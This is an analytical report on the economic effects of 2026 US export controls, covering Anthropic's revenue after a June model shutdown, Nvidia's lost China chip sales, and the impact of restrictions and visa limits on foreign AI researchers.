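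Other suppliers tried to profit from the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, list several product launches as the market's response. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Models take more than a day or two to build, so Z.ai and Rio must have started theirs before the order. The order gave them a selling point and perhaps a reason to launch sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that use Qwen, but they don't show that the order influenced either choice.

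Graylin and Rosenwasser's most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that routes software developers' requests to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This is very weak evidence of the shutdown's effect, because most of the rise must have come before the order. They published the figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

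The OpenRouter figure also counts tokens, and OpenRouter cautions, according to Sacra, that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending. If the other 39 per cent of tokens went to American models at ten times the price, the Chinese models would have received only about 14 per cent of the money. That price ratio is invented, but any large gap in price would have the same effect. The figure also leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and those cloud services alone brought Anthropic almost half of its 2025 revenue.

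Customers who want to leave American suppliers have few good options. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might switch to models from their own countries, but that Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. The leading open models are Chinese. Kahn notes that a Western company that runs one risks its reputation even if no data goes to China, and that the US government might one day forbid American firms to use them.

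When customers leave Anthropic, the money it loses doesn't necessarily go to a Chinese developer. A customer may switch to OpenAI, which keeps the revenue in the United States. Customers also make this switch for ordinary commercial reasons. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A customer may also choose a Chinese open-weight model but pay an American company to run it. Fireworks offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on computers in the United States. Z.ai gains users and reputation when others run GLM-5.2, but it collects revenue only when customers buy its own services. A ban can therefore cost American developers a lot of revenue without giving Chinese developers much to spend on training.

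### What Anthropic's growth can show

Anthropic's sales kept rising after the shutdown. According to Sacra, the run rate reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in late May, and revenue grew 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third. This rules out a mass departure of customers. If Anthropic had permanently lost 30 per cent of its sales, for example, its July run rate would have been about $93 billion without the loss, roughly double the late-May level.

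A smaller loss could easily be hidden, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without the order. If 5 per cent of sales had gone elsewhere for good, the loss would be worth more than $3 billion a year. Yet at the pace of June and July, revenue growth would have offset the drop in about ten days, and no one would have noticed it in a figure that the company releases only occasionally.

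Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the shutdown, from an increase of $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters to $5.4 billion between the second and third. Distrust caused by the order could be part of the explanation, but the slowdown can't be used to estimate its effect because other factors could also explain it. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown mainly to competition, citing customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, and data-retention terms that made Fable harder to sell. The post also mentions claims that customers use less over the summer.

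The timing of the order makes third-quarter growth look slightly stronger, because all eighteen days fell in the second quarter. If Anthropic lost $230 million of sales in those days, third-quarter growth would have been 44 per cent without that loss, instead of 47.

In the spring before the shutdown, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Mythos Preview (the forerunner of Mythos 5), only to selected partners, yet its second-quarter revenue was 144 per cent higher than its first-quarter revenue. Futurum Group attributes the growth mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, neither of which needed Mythos. This is good evidence that a developer can grow for a few months without selling its strongest model widely. It is weaker evidence about how restrictions affect customers' trust, because Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and customers who had never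 had access did not have to worry about losing it.

Quarterly sales figures by country would be much more informative. Everyone lost access in June, but only foreign customers had reason to think that the US government might single them out next time. If foreign and American sales had been growing at similar rates, and foreign sales then fell behind from July, the gap would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue lost to distrust.

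### What investors did

Reid's warning was mainly about investment. Developers and cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to profit from the best models, and that plan fails if the government withdraws each model that succeeds. But he said the warning applied only if the order was more than temporary. Linthicum predicted that Anthropic and the administration would make peace within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. Peace took longer than he expected, and by December the Commerce Department had not issued another order of this kind. Linthicum also thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. OpenAI later released Astra and told investors that the release had accelerated its growth.

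The only immediate market reaction on record is a 3.7 per cent fall in a contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its shares were on sale, reported in Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown of Fable*. Applied to the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that fall would be a loss of about $36 billion, far more than eighteen days of revenue. But traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions in the contract, so its price is weak evidence of what large investors thought.

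The share offering in November is a better test, because investors had to put up money. Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including all the shares it has promised. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It was the largest initial public offering in history, and the shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day. Five months after the order, investors were still willing to fund the company on a large scale.

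The Paypers reports that some prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. They lowered it again after the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology shares fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. Neither the briefing nor the market fall was directly related to export controls, but fear of another order could still have reduced the price a little. If that fear took 1 per cent off what investors paid for the same number of shares, it cost more than $1 billion, over four times the $230 million estimate for missed sales.

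Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to government action, including licensing restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes another warning, that chip export controls could "constrain our international expansion" because they may limit where Anthropic and its partners can build data centres. Chip controls can therefore reduce a model developer's foreign sales even when it is free to sell its models anywhere. The warnings are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, because companies list every serious risk they can think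 of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills 94 pages.

Lost revenue would strain Anthropic's finances before it reduced the company's computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year from October 2026. It must pay for much of this even if it lacks the customers to use it. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could absorb a loss of $2.3 billion, the upper bound, without cancelling a training run. A permanent loss of $14 billion a year would equal a fifth of the $69.8 billion. Anthropic would then have to borrow or sell more shares, and investors would probably demand higher returns because it had lost its foreign customers.

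## How much revenue do chip controls cost, and does the loss reach AI development?

Chip controls have probably cost Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, far more than the June shutdown cost Anthropic. If China had kept its earlier share of Nvidia's sales, the company would have taken in about $27 billion more in the year to January 2026, assuming it could have made the extra chips. Late in that year it was already selling all it could make, so its real loss was probably much smaller. There is little sign that the loss has reduced spending on AI research.

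### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's annual report put sales to China and Hong Kong at $7.1 billion, or 26 per cent of revenue, in the year to January 2022, the last full financial year before the controls. Later figures aren't strictly comparable because Nvidia has since begun to count sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives three years of figures on the new basis.

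| Financial year ending | Total revenue | China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The controls were in force throughout these years, but sales in China doubled between the first and the second because Chinese firms bought the H20 and other chips that stayed within the limits. Sales fell only after the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

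The new method still misses some Chinese demand. It counts a sale as Chinese if ByteDance buys chips directly for a data centre in Malaysia, but not if a Malaysian cloud company buys the same chips and rents them to ByteDance. Smuggled chips aren't recorded as Chinese sales either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims, using its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Nvidia still earned revenue from those chips, so the fall in its recorded Chinese sales overstates what the controls cost it.

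The controls on Nvidia's H20 chip provide the clearest example of lost revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to April 2025 and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Adding the charge to these lost sales would partly double-count the loss, because revenue from the sales would have covered the cost of making the chips.

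Nvidia recovered little of this money after the government allowed H20 sales again. Fortune (2025) reported that the company sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025. It sold some H20 stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million. By late October it had made about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

Other chipmakers lost less. AMD expected charges of up to $800 million when the same licence requirement reached its MI308 chip.

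If China had again supplied 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and sales everywhere else had been the same, Chinese sales for the whole year would have been about $47 billion instead of $20 billion, a loss of about $27 billion. A second estimate comes from the revenue goals used to set executives' pay. The Energy Mag reports that after the H20 restriction the most ambitious goal for the year fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, which implies an expected loss of up to $30 billion. The adjustment may have been generous, because executives benefit from an easier target. Actual revenue was $216 billion, above even the original goal, because other customers bought so much, but Nvidia could still have earned more with China open.

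### What Nvidia now expects from China

Nvidia no longer counts on selling AI chips to China. In August 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China. Actual revenue for that next quarter was $115.8 billion. That included $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, mostly or entirely of the H200, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Without those sales, revenue would still have exceeded the forecast by more than $5 billion.

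Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and hasn't explained why. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia sold to China under licence that quarter.

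We can't attribute all of Nvidia's missing Chinese revenue in 2026 to American controls, because Beijing could have kept the H200 out even if Washington had removed every restriction on it. Beijing might be more willing to admit Nvidia's newest chips, which have no Chinese equivalent, but the United States has never offered to sell them. Beijing may also resist American chips partly because Washington has cut off the supply before, in which case the earlier controls indirectly caused some of the present loss.

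### If Nvidia sells every chip it can make

Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips in a quarter. Chinese companies want 100,000 of them at $33,000 each, and buyers elsewhere want 1.2 million at $30,000 each. If the US government allows the Chinese sales, Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to China and 900,000 to the other buyers. If it forbids them, Nvidia sells all one million to the other buyers. Its Chinese revenue falls by $3.3 billion, but its total revenue falls by only $300 million, because it sells those 100,000 chips elsewhere for $3,000 less each. The other buyers get 11 per cent more chips than they would if the Chinese sales were allowed.

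The argument depends on a real limit on production. Nvidia needs factories to make its processors, memory to go with them, and plants to package them together. A shortage of any of these limits how many chips it can sell, so its Chinese and American customers compete for the same supply.

There is good evidence of an AI chip shortage since late 2025. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that cloud providers had sold out and that customers were fully using even its older chips. A year later demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). By then Nvidia had signed multiyear agreements to secure memory and was considering paying suppliers in advance so they could expand sooner.

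The November 2026 rule on rented chips threatens sales to cloud companies abroad that had planned to serve Chinese customers. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A UBS analyst cited in the German article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* estimated that export controls put up to 10 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at risk.

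Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects no loss. The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama* reports her saying that the cloud companies are largely finding other customers for the capacity they had meant for China. UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent after considering the rule, and Kress said customers wanted more than it could supply even at that rate.

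These views differ less than they seem to. Nvidia's results and forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the year to January 2028, so the Jefferies range is 6 to 8 per cent of that. If other customers would buy at least that much more than Nvidia can supply, their orders will replace the Chinese demand. Kress's forecast can't be checked until the results arrive. She has a reason to reassure investors, but misleading them could expose the company to lawsuits.

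### When a lost sale is really lost

The reasoning fails if Nvidia has spare capacity or if no other customer wants the chip. The H20 is the clearest example, because it appealed mainly to customers who couldn't buy anything better. Once the rules changed, the finished chips had few other buyers. Nvidia couldn't turn them into better chips, though it could still put its future production capacity to other uses.

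The loss from the H200s in Hong Kong is harder to assess. American companies could use these chips, and Nvidia had to certify that selling them to China would take no capacity from American customers. If that was true, Nvidia made them with capacity it didn't need for other orders, and it loses money if China never takes them. Otherwise, the chips used memory and packaging that American developers were waiting for, and they currently help neither country's AI programmes.

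Limits on chip production also change over time. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia bases its orders partly on how many chips it expects to sell, so with secure access to China it might order more, and its suppliers might build more factories. A ban mostly changes who gets the chips over a quarter or two, but over several years it could also reduce how many the industry makes.

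Chip controls could cost Nvidia more if demand fell. Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of component purchases in the year to January 2028 and $92 billion in the year after. If American companies cut their spending on data centres, Nvidia would have too many components and would lack Chinese customers to make up for the lost sales. Access to China therefore has some value as insurance, even in years when Nvidia can sell everything elsewhere. That value depends on China still wanting the chips when American demand falls, which is doubtful after its treatment of the H200.

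### The government's share

The US government collects its 25 per cent share of H200 sales to China through an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, on their way from Taiwan to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this arrangement.

If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026, it raised $600 million. The amount may be lower, because Nvidia has not said how much of the total came from the H200, and a chip's declared value at the border can be less than its final price. Tariff receipts go to the Treasury, so they help AI research only if Congress spends them on it.

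An earlier plan would have given the government 15 per cent of H20 sales, but Fortune reported in August 2025 that no regulation had yet put it into effect. That share of the $50 million of H20s sold by October would have been only $7.5 million.

The tariff also makes China a less attractive customer. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If Nvidia also pays the $25 tariff on a $100 sale to China, it keeps $50, compared with $75 from an American buyer. It would have to charge the Chinese buyer about $133 to make the same $75. When chips are scarce, Nvidia therefore earns more by selling to Americans, unless Chinese buyers pay about a third more. When it has spare chips, selling them to China is still profitable.

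### Does Nvidia spend less on research?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the controls in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). Like the Internet Governance Project, it argues that lost foreign sales leave less money for research. It adds that the American market alone is too small to support a leading chip company.

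This is a reasonable account of how chip companies work, but ITIF offers no company-level evidence that the controls have reduced research, and Nvidia's figures since then don't support that claim. Nvidia's spending on research and development rose 58 per cent in the year after the H20 restriction, from $4.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia 2026). Customers with headquarters in the United States bought $149.6 billion of its products in the year to January 2026, more than Nvidia had sold worldwide the year before. Many of those customers are cloud companies that rely partly on foreign demand, but they don't need Chinese demand to keep buying.

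Nvidia's research spending might have grown faster still if the company had kept its Chinese sales. If it had earned the extra $27 billion and spent the usual 8 or 9 per cent of it on research, that would have added about $2.3 billion over the year. But Nvidia doesn't seem short of money for research. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses. At that rate it pays out $2.3 billion in about a week. It could fund a promising project of that size by buying back slightly fewer shares.

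Smaller suppliers may not have this choice. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with those whose Chinese customers did not. After adjusting for market movements, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent, an average loss of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also declined. They often stopped supplying other Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or allied countries.

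The study is better evidence than Nvidia's accounts in one way, because its comparison group gives some idea of what would have happened without the controls. Unlike Nvidia, the suppliers in the study had no queue of other buyers to replace the sales they lost. The study also covers many kinds of technology and mostly measures restrictions from before the AI boom. Its findings would be a poor guide to how much Nvidia loses while chips are scarce. They would be a better guide if demand for AI chips fell, or for a supplier that depends on China and can't easily find new customers.

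### Does the loss reach AI developers?

Nvidia also helps finance the companies that build models. GamesBeat reported in late 2025 that it planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would then buy its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has also agreed to provide $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Lenders charge less when a rich company backs a loan. If export controls weakened Nvidia badly enough, computing power would become more expensive or harder for OpenAI to get.

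Nvidia is far from that point. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than twice the highest estimate of what it lost in China during the entire previous financial year. A general fall in demand for AI would threaten its support for OpenAI much more than the losses in China do, and would also hurt OpenAI's own revenue.

A ban can also help developers by making chips easier to get or cheaper. When Nvidia can't sell to China, its other customers can get chips sooner. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that American developers have been short of chips and compete for them with companies abroad. If the ban also lowers prices, Nvidia's customers save the money it loses on the price cut. In the example above, a cut of $1,000 per chip on a million chips would cost Nvidia $1 billion and save its customers the same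 amount. Nvidia's revenue is therefore a poor measure of a chip ban's effect on American AI.

It's hard to say how much American developers have gained. Companies in Europe and the Gulf also buy from Nvidia, so American developers get only some of the chips that China doesn't get. The main benefit is probably earlier delivery, because Nvidia has been honouring prices it agreed before its own costs rose. It plans new prices for the year to January 2028. If Chinese companies could bid too, Nvidia could raise those prices further, and American developers would then pay more for computing power.

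### Does a ban give China's market to Huawei?

ITIF and Jensen Huang also object that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain the customers Nvidia loses in China. ITIF cites forecasts that Huawei's Ascend 910C would match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. This objection is consistent with Kress's reassurance to investors, since Nvidia can sell all its chips this year and still face a stronger rival in 2030.

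AI Frontiers replies that Huawei can't yet make enough chips to take much business from Nvidia outside China. It cites an estimate of 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and notes that Huawei's own plans include nothing to compete with the H200 before the end of 2027. These limits are a good reason to doubt that Huawei will soon win customers in other countries. The argument applies less to China, where the shortage means that Huawei can sell whatever it makes. A ban on Nvidia's sales there may not increase Huawei's sales immediately, but it does assure Huawei of buyers for the chips from new factories.

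Supporters of exports also hope that customers who buy American chips will use American models. David Sacks has warned that China is offering developing countries Huawei chips together with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. AI Frontiers considers the comparison with Huawei's telephone networks misleading, because a buyer of Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use its software, while Nvidia's chips run any model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, so selling chips to China has mainly helped competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains some loyalty from programmers who learn its software, but that loyalty helps it sell chips and does little for American models.

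ITIF supports keeping restrictions on the machines that make chips, especially the most advanced lithography systems, although it admits that they impose costs on American and allied toolmakers. It argues that China can't easily replace those machines, while a ban on finished chips gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own and a market for them. Banning machines instead of chips shifts the loss from Nvidia, which has other buyers waiting, to toolmakers that may have fewer.

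## What happens to AI development when foreign researchers are shut out?

While chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace a Chinese customer with another buyer. A senior AI researcher is harder to replace, because few people know how to build frontier models and every competitor wants to hire them. A broad and lasting ban on foreign staff could therefore hurt American AI more than the revenue losses described so far. The US government has barred a developer's foreign staff from a frontier model only once, at Anthropic in June 2026, and it eased that ban after two weeks, so most of the useful evidence comes from visa policy.

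### How many top researchers come from abroad

The most widely quoted figures come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. It covers researchers whose papers were accepted for the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The conference accepted 2,671 papers, about a quarter of those submitted. MacroPolo calls these researchers "top-tier" and treats them as roughly the best 20 per cent in AI. It assigns each researcher to the country where they took their first degree.

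In 2022, 38 per cent of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 per cent from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. About 63 per cent therefore had first degrees from foreign universities.

Many articles give a higher figure. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026 that more than two-thirds had trained abroad, but that number comes from the first edition of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020), which was based on the 2019 conference. Between 2019 and 2022 the American-educated share rose from about 31 to 37 per cent and the Chinese-educated share from 27 to 38 per cent, while the share from all other countries fell from about 42 to 25 per cent. American institutions thus relied slightly less on researchers educated abroad, but much more on those educated in China. The conference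 accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the number of researchers from other countries may not have fallen much, if at all, even though their share did.

The United States would find it hard to replace its Chinese researchers with graduates of its own universities. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* reports, from the same 2022 data, that China educated 47 per cent of the world's top-tier researchers and the United States 18 per cent. These figures count researchers by where they took their first degree, which Brookings says can understate China's contribution. Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, grew up in China but would be counted as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

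Some newer figures under MacroPolo's name look unreliable. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* states that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The same number appears on a web page presented as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. That page also says that China's share of top researchers rose to 38 per cent in 2024, but version 2.0 had already put it at 47 per cent in 2022. A companion article on the same site is dated June 2020 but discusses a conference held in 2024. Until someone explains these conflicts, the 2022 data are the better guide, though they are now four years old.

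### The claim about laboratory staff

Conference authors are an imperfect stand-in for the people who build frontier models, because many are academics and companies keep some of their most valuable work secret. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories "runs up to 70 percent", but they give no source, and Just Security says that company-level figures are not public.

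The claim may come from one of two other statistics. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It covered 217 people, chosen for their publications and citations between 2010 and 2021, and about 74 per cent of them held university posts while publishing that work. An American who went abroad for a doctorate would also count as foreign-educated. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that roughly 70 per cent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, but many of those workers have nothing to do with AI.

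Both statistics make a high foreign-born share at Anthropic or OpenAI plausible, but neither measures it. Even an accurate figure would overstate how many employees an export control affects. Export law generally treats citizens and permanent residents as Americans wherever they were born, so a researcher from Beijing who has become a citizen can use a controlled model freely. Most people in the CSET study were late in their careers or retired, and many had probably settled permanently. A laboratory with younger staff would have more people on temporary visas. A count of foreign-born staff doesn't establish Graylin and Rosenwasser's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models.

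Immigrants also start many American AI companies. The Institute for Progress's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) examined the 42 American firms on a Forbes list of promising AI start-ups and found that 25 of them, or 60 per cent, had at least one immigrant founder. Restricting immigration could therefore prevent some companies from being founded, a loss that surveys of current staff would not measure.

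### What the June order did to staff

The June order covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its customers, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. They kept their jobs and visas but could no longer use the two models.

Mayer Brown notes that the 26 June exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to the more dangerous version of the model four days before the safer one. The department probably wanted the people who defend critical infrastructure back at work first, but restoring access in that order makes little sense as a way to manage the risk from foreign staff.

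Anthropic has not said how much work it lost. If half of its technical employees were foreign persons and did no work for the fourteen days before the exemption, the company would have lost about 2 per cent of a year's technical work. The real loss must have been far smaller, since those employees could work on other models and on projects that didn't need the newest one. The order could still have hurt if it locked out people needed to repair the safeguards.

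Although the order was short-lived, it worried other companies. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a wider crackdown on foreign talent. According to Just Security's summary of that reporting, administration officials had earlier proposed barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but the White House left the idea out of its early June executive order on AI because the industry objected. The State of AI reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff about the matter over the weekend after the letter. If the reports are right, officials had considered restricting foreign staff across the industry before anyone raised the jailbreak in Fable 5.

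The settlement covered only Anthropic's two models, so the government could send a similar letter to another laboratory about its next model. A foreign researcher choosing between an American job and one in London or Beijing now has to consider that such a letter might cut them off from their own project. There is no data yet on whether this risk has changed anyone's choice.

### Barring people from a model and barring them from the country

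A ban on using a model takes effect immediately and can end just as quickly. It affects people who already work at the company, but they can usually move to other tasks, and they remain in the United States, where another employer can hire them. Visa limits work slowly and mostly affect people who have not yet arrived. Someone who can't get a visa never joins the American laboratory, but may still be able to use its models as a customer abroad.

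Employers can also get around one of the two restrictions more easily than the other. A company that can't bring an engineer to California can often hire the same person in Toronto. That wouldn't help under an order like the one of June 2026, which applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Toronto. If the government imposed both restrictions together, an American developer would have almost no lawful way to have a foreign researcher work on its best models without a licence.

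Licensing large numbers of foreign researchers is slow. According to Just Security, each deemed export application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the person will pass technology on. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which separately govern military technology, are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

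Language models also make the old rules harder to follow. An aerospace company can lock a controlled drawing in a folder and record who opens it, but a language model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored, for instance when an employee tests whether it will help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends recording what employees ask an internal model and what it answers. It also recommends stricter checks for staff with more access. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of official lists, while those who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would have their foreign ties closely investigated.

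Vetting the staff who need the most sensitive access seems much better than excluding people by nationality, since only a small part of the staff needs that access. But California law gives job applicants the right to see some of the reports that outside investigators write about them, and a counterintelligence investigator will not want to share one. Just Security hopes the government will do some of the vetting itself. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June letter directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of support.

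### Do foreign researchers leave?

Most foreign AI researchers who come to the United States have stayed. In the CSET study of leading researchers, 87 per cent of those born or educated abroad still had an American affiliation in September 2022. About 90 per cent of international students who earn AI doctorates in the United States stay at first, and more than 80 per cent stay for at least five years, according to CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*.

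Researchers from China follow the same pattern. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later, though many had moved from universities to companies. They stayed through a pandemic, two rounds of visa restrictions and poor relations between the two countries. But they had established careers and often families in the United States, so their decisions are weak evidence of what students in China who have yet to choose a doctoral programme will do. Carnegie also observes that Chinese companies and universities now offer frontier work that hardly existed there five or ten years ago.

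Researchers who leave one American AI company may also join another. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. The United States kept him because he could move to Google, an option he would not have had under an industry-wide restriction.

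Fewer researchers now move between countries. MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of top-tier researchers in 2022 were working outside the country of their first degree, down 13 percentage points from 2019. In 2019 nearly all the Indian researchers in the sample had gone abroad, whereas in 2022 a fifth had stayed in India. Better opportunities at home explain part of the decline, and pandemic travel rules may explain some of the rest, so American policy can't account for all of it.

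### What studies of visa limits have found

Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used sudden changes in the H-1B programme, which lets American employers hire foreign professionals for several years. In 2004 the annual limit on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. To separate the effect of the restriction from other reasons people move, Glennon compared multinational companies that relied heavily on these visas with others that relied on them less. She also used later years in which the government chose among applications by lottery, so some companies lost more applicants than others by chance.

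The companies that lost more visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimates that they added about 0.4 foreign employees for each visa refused, and that the most international companies added about 0.9. Because a lottery allocated the visas, this is strong evidence that the visa limits caused the hiring abroad. However, the companies were not AI laboratories, and the estimates don't measure how productive the employees were abroad.

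The result suggests that a large AI developer with offices abroad would move much of the work it could no longer do in California to those offices. The American economy would lose the jobs and some of the learning that spreads when people change employers. A start-up with no foreign office would lose the researcher altogether. Some of the hiring would happen in China, which would work against any government effort to hold China back.

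Political hostility can have a similar effect without any formal limit. The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage, and investigated many academics over undisclosed links to China. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared the careers of ethnically Chinese students with those of other students as US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who entered became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries.

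These numbers reflect the whole deterioration in relations, including visa checks and the trade war, and most of the period in question came before the China Initiative. They also cover science in general, not just AI. Still, the gap between 16 and 4 per cent fits the Carnegie result. Tension seems to discourage people from coming far more than it drives out those already settled.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. Publication records also showed more such researchers moving to Chinese institutions after 2018. The survey shows that anxiety was widespread, but people who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer it, and most people who think about leaving a country don't leave. China was also spending heavily to attract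 scientists in those years, so the prosecutions can't explain all of the rise in departures.

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Officials later clarified that it did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from another status, such as a student visa, so it falls mainly on employers who recruit directly from abroad.

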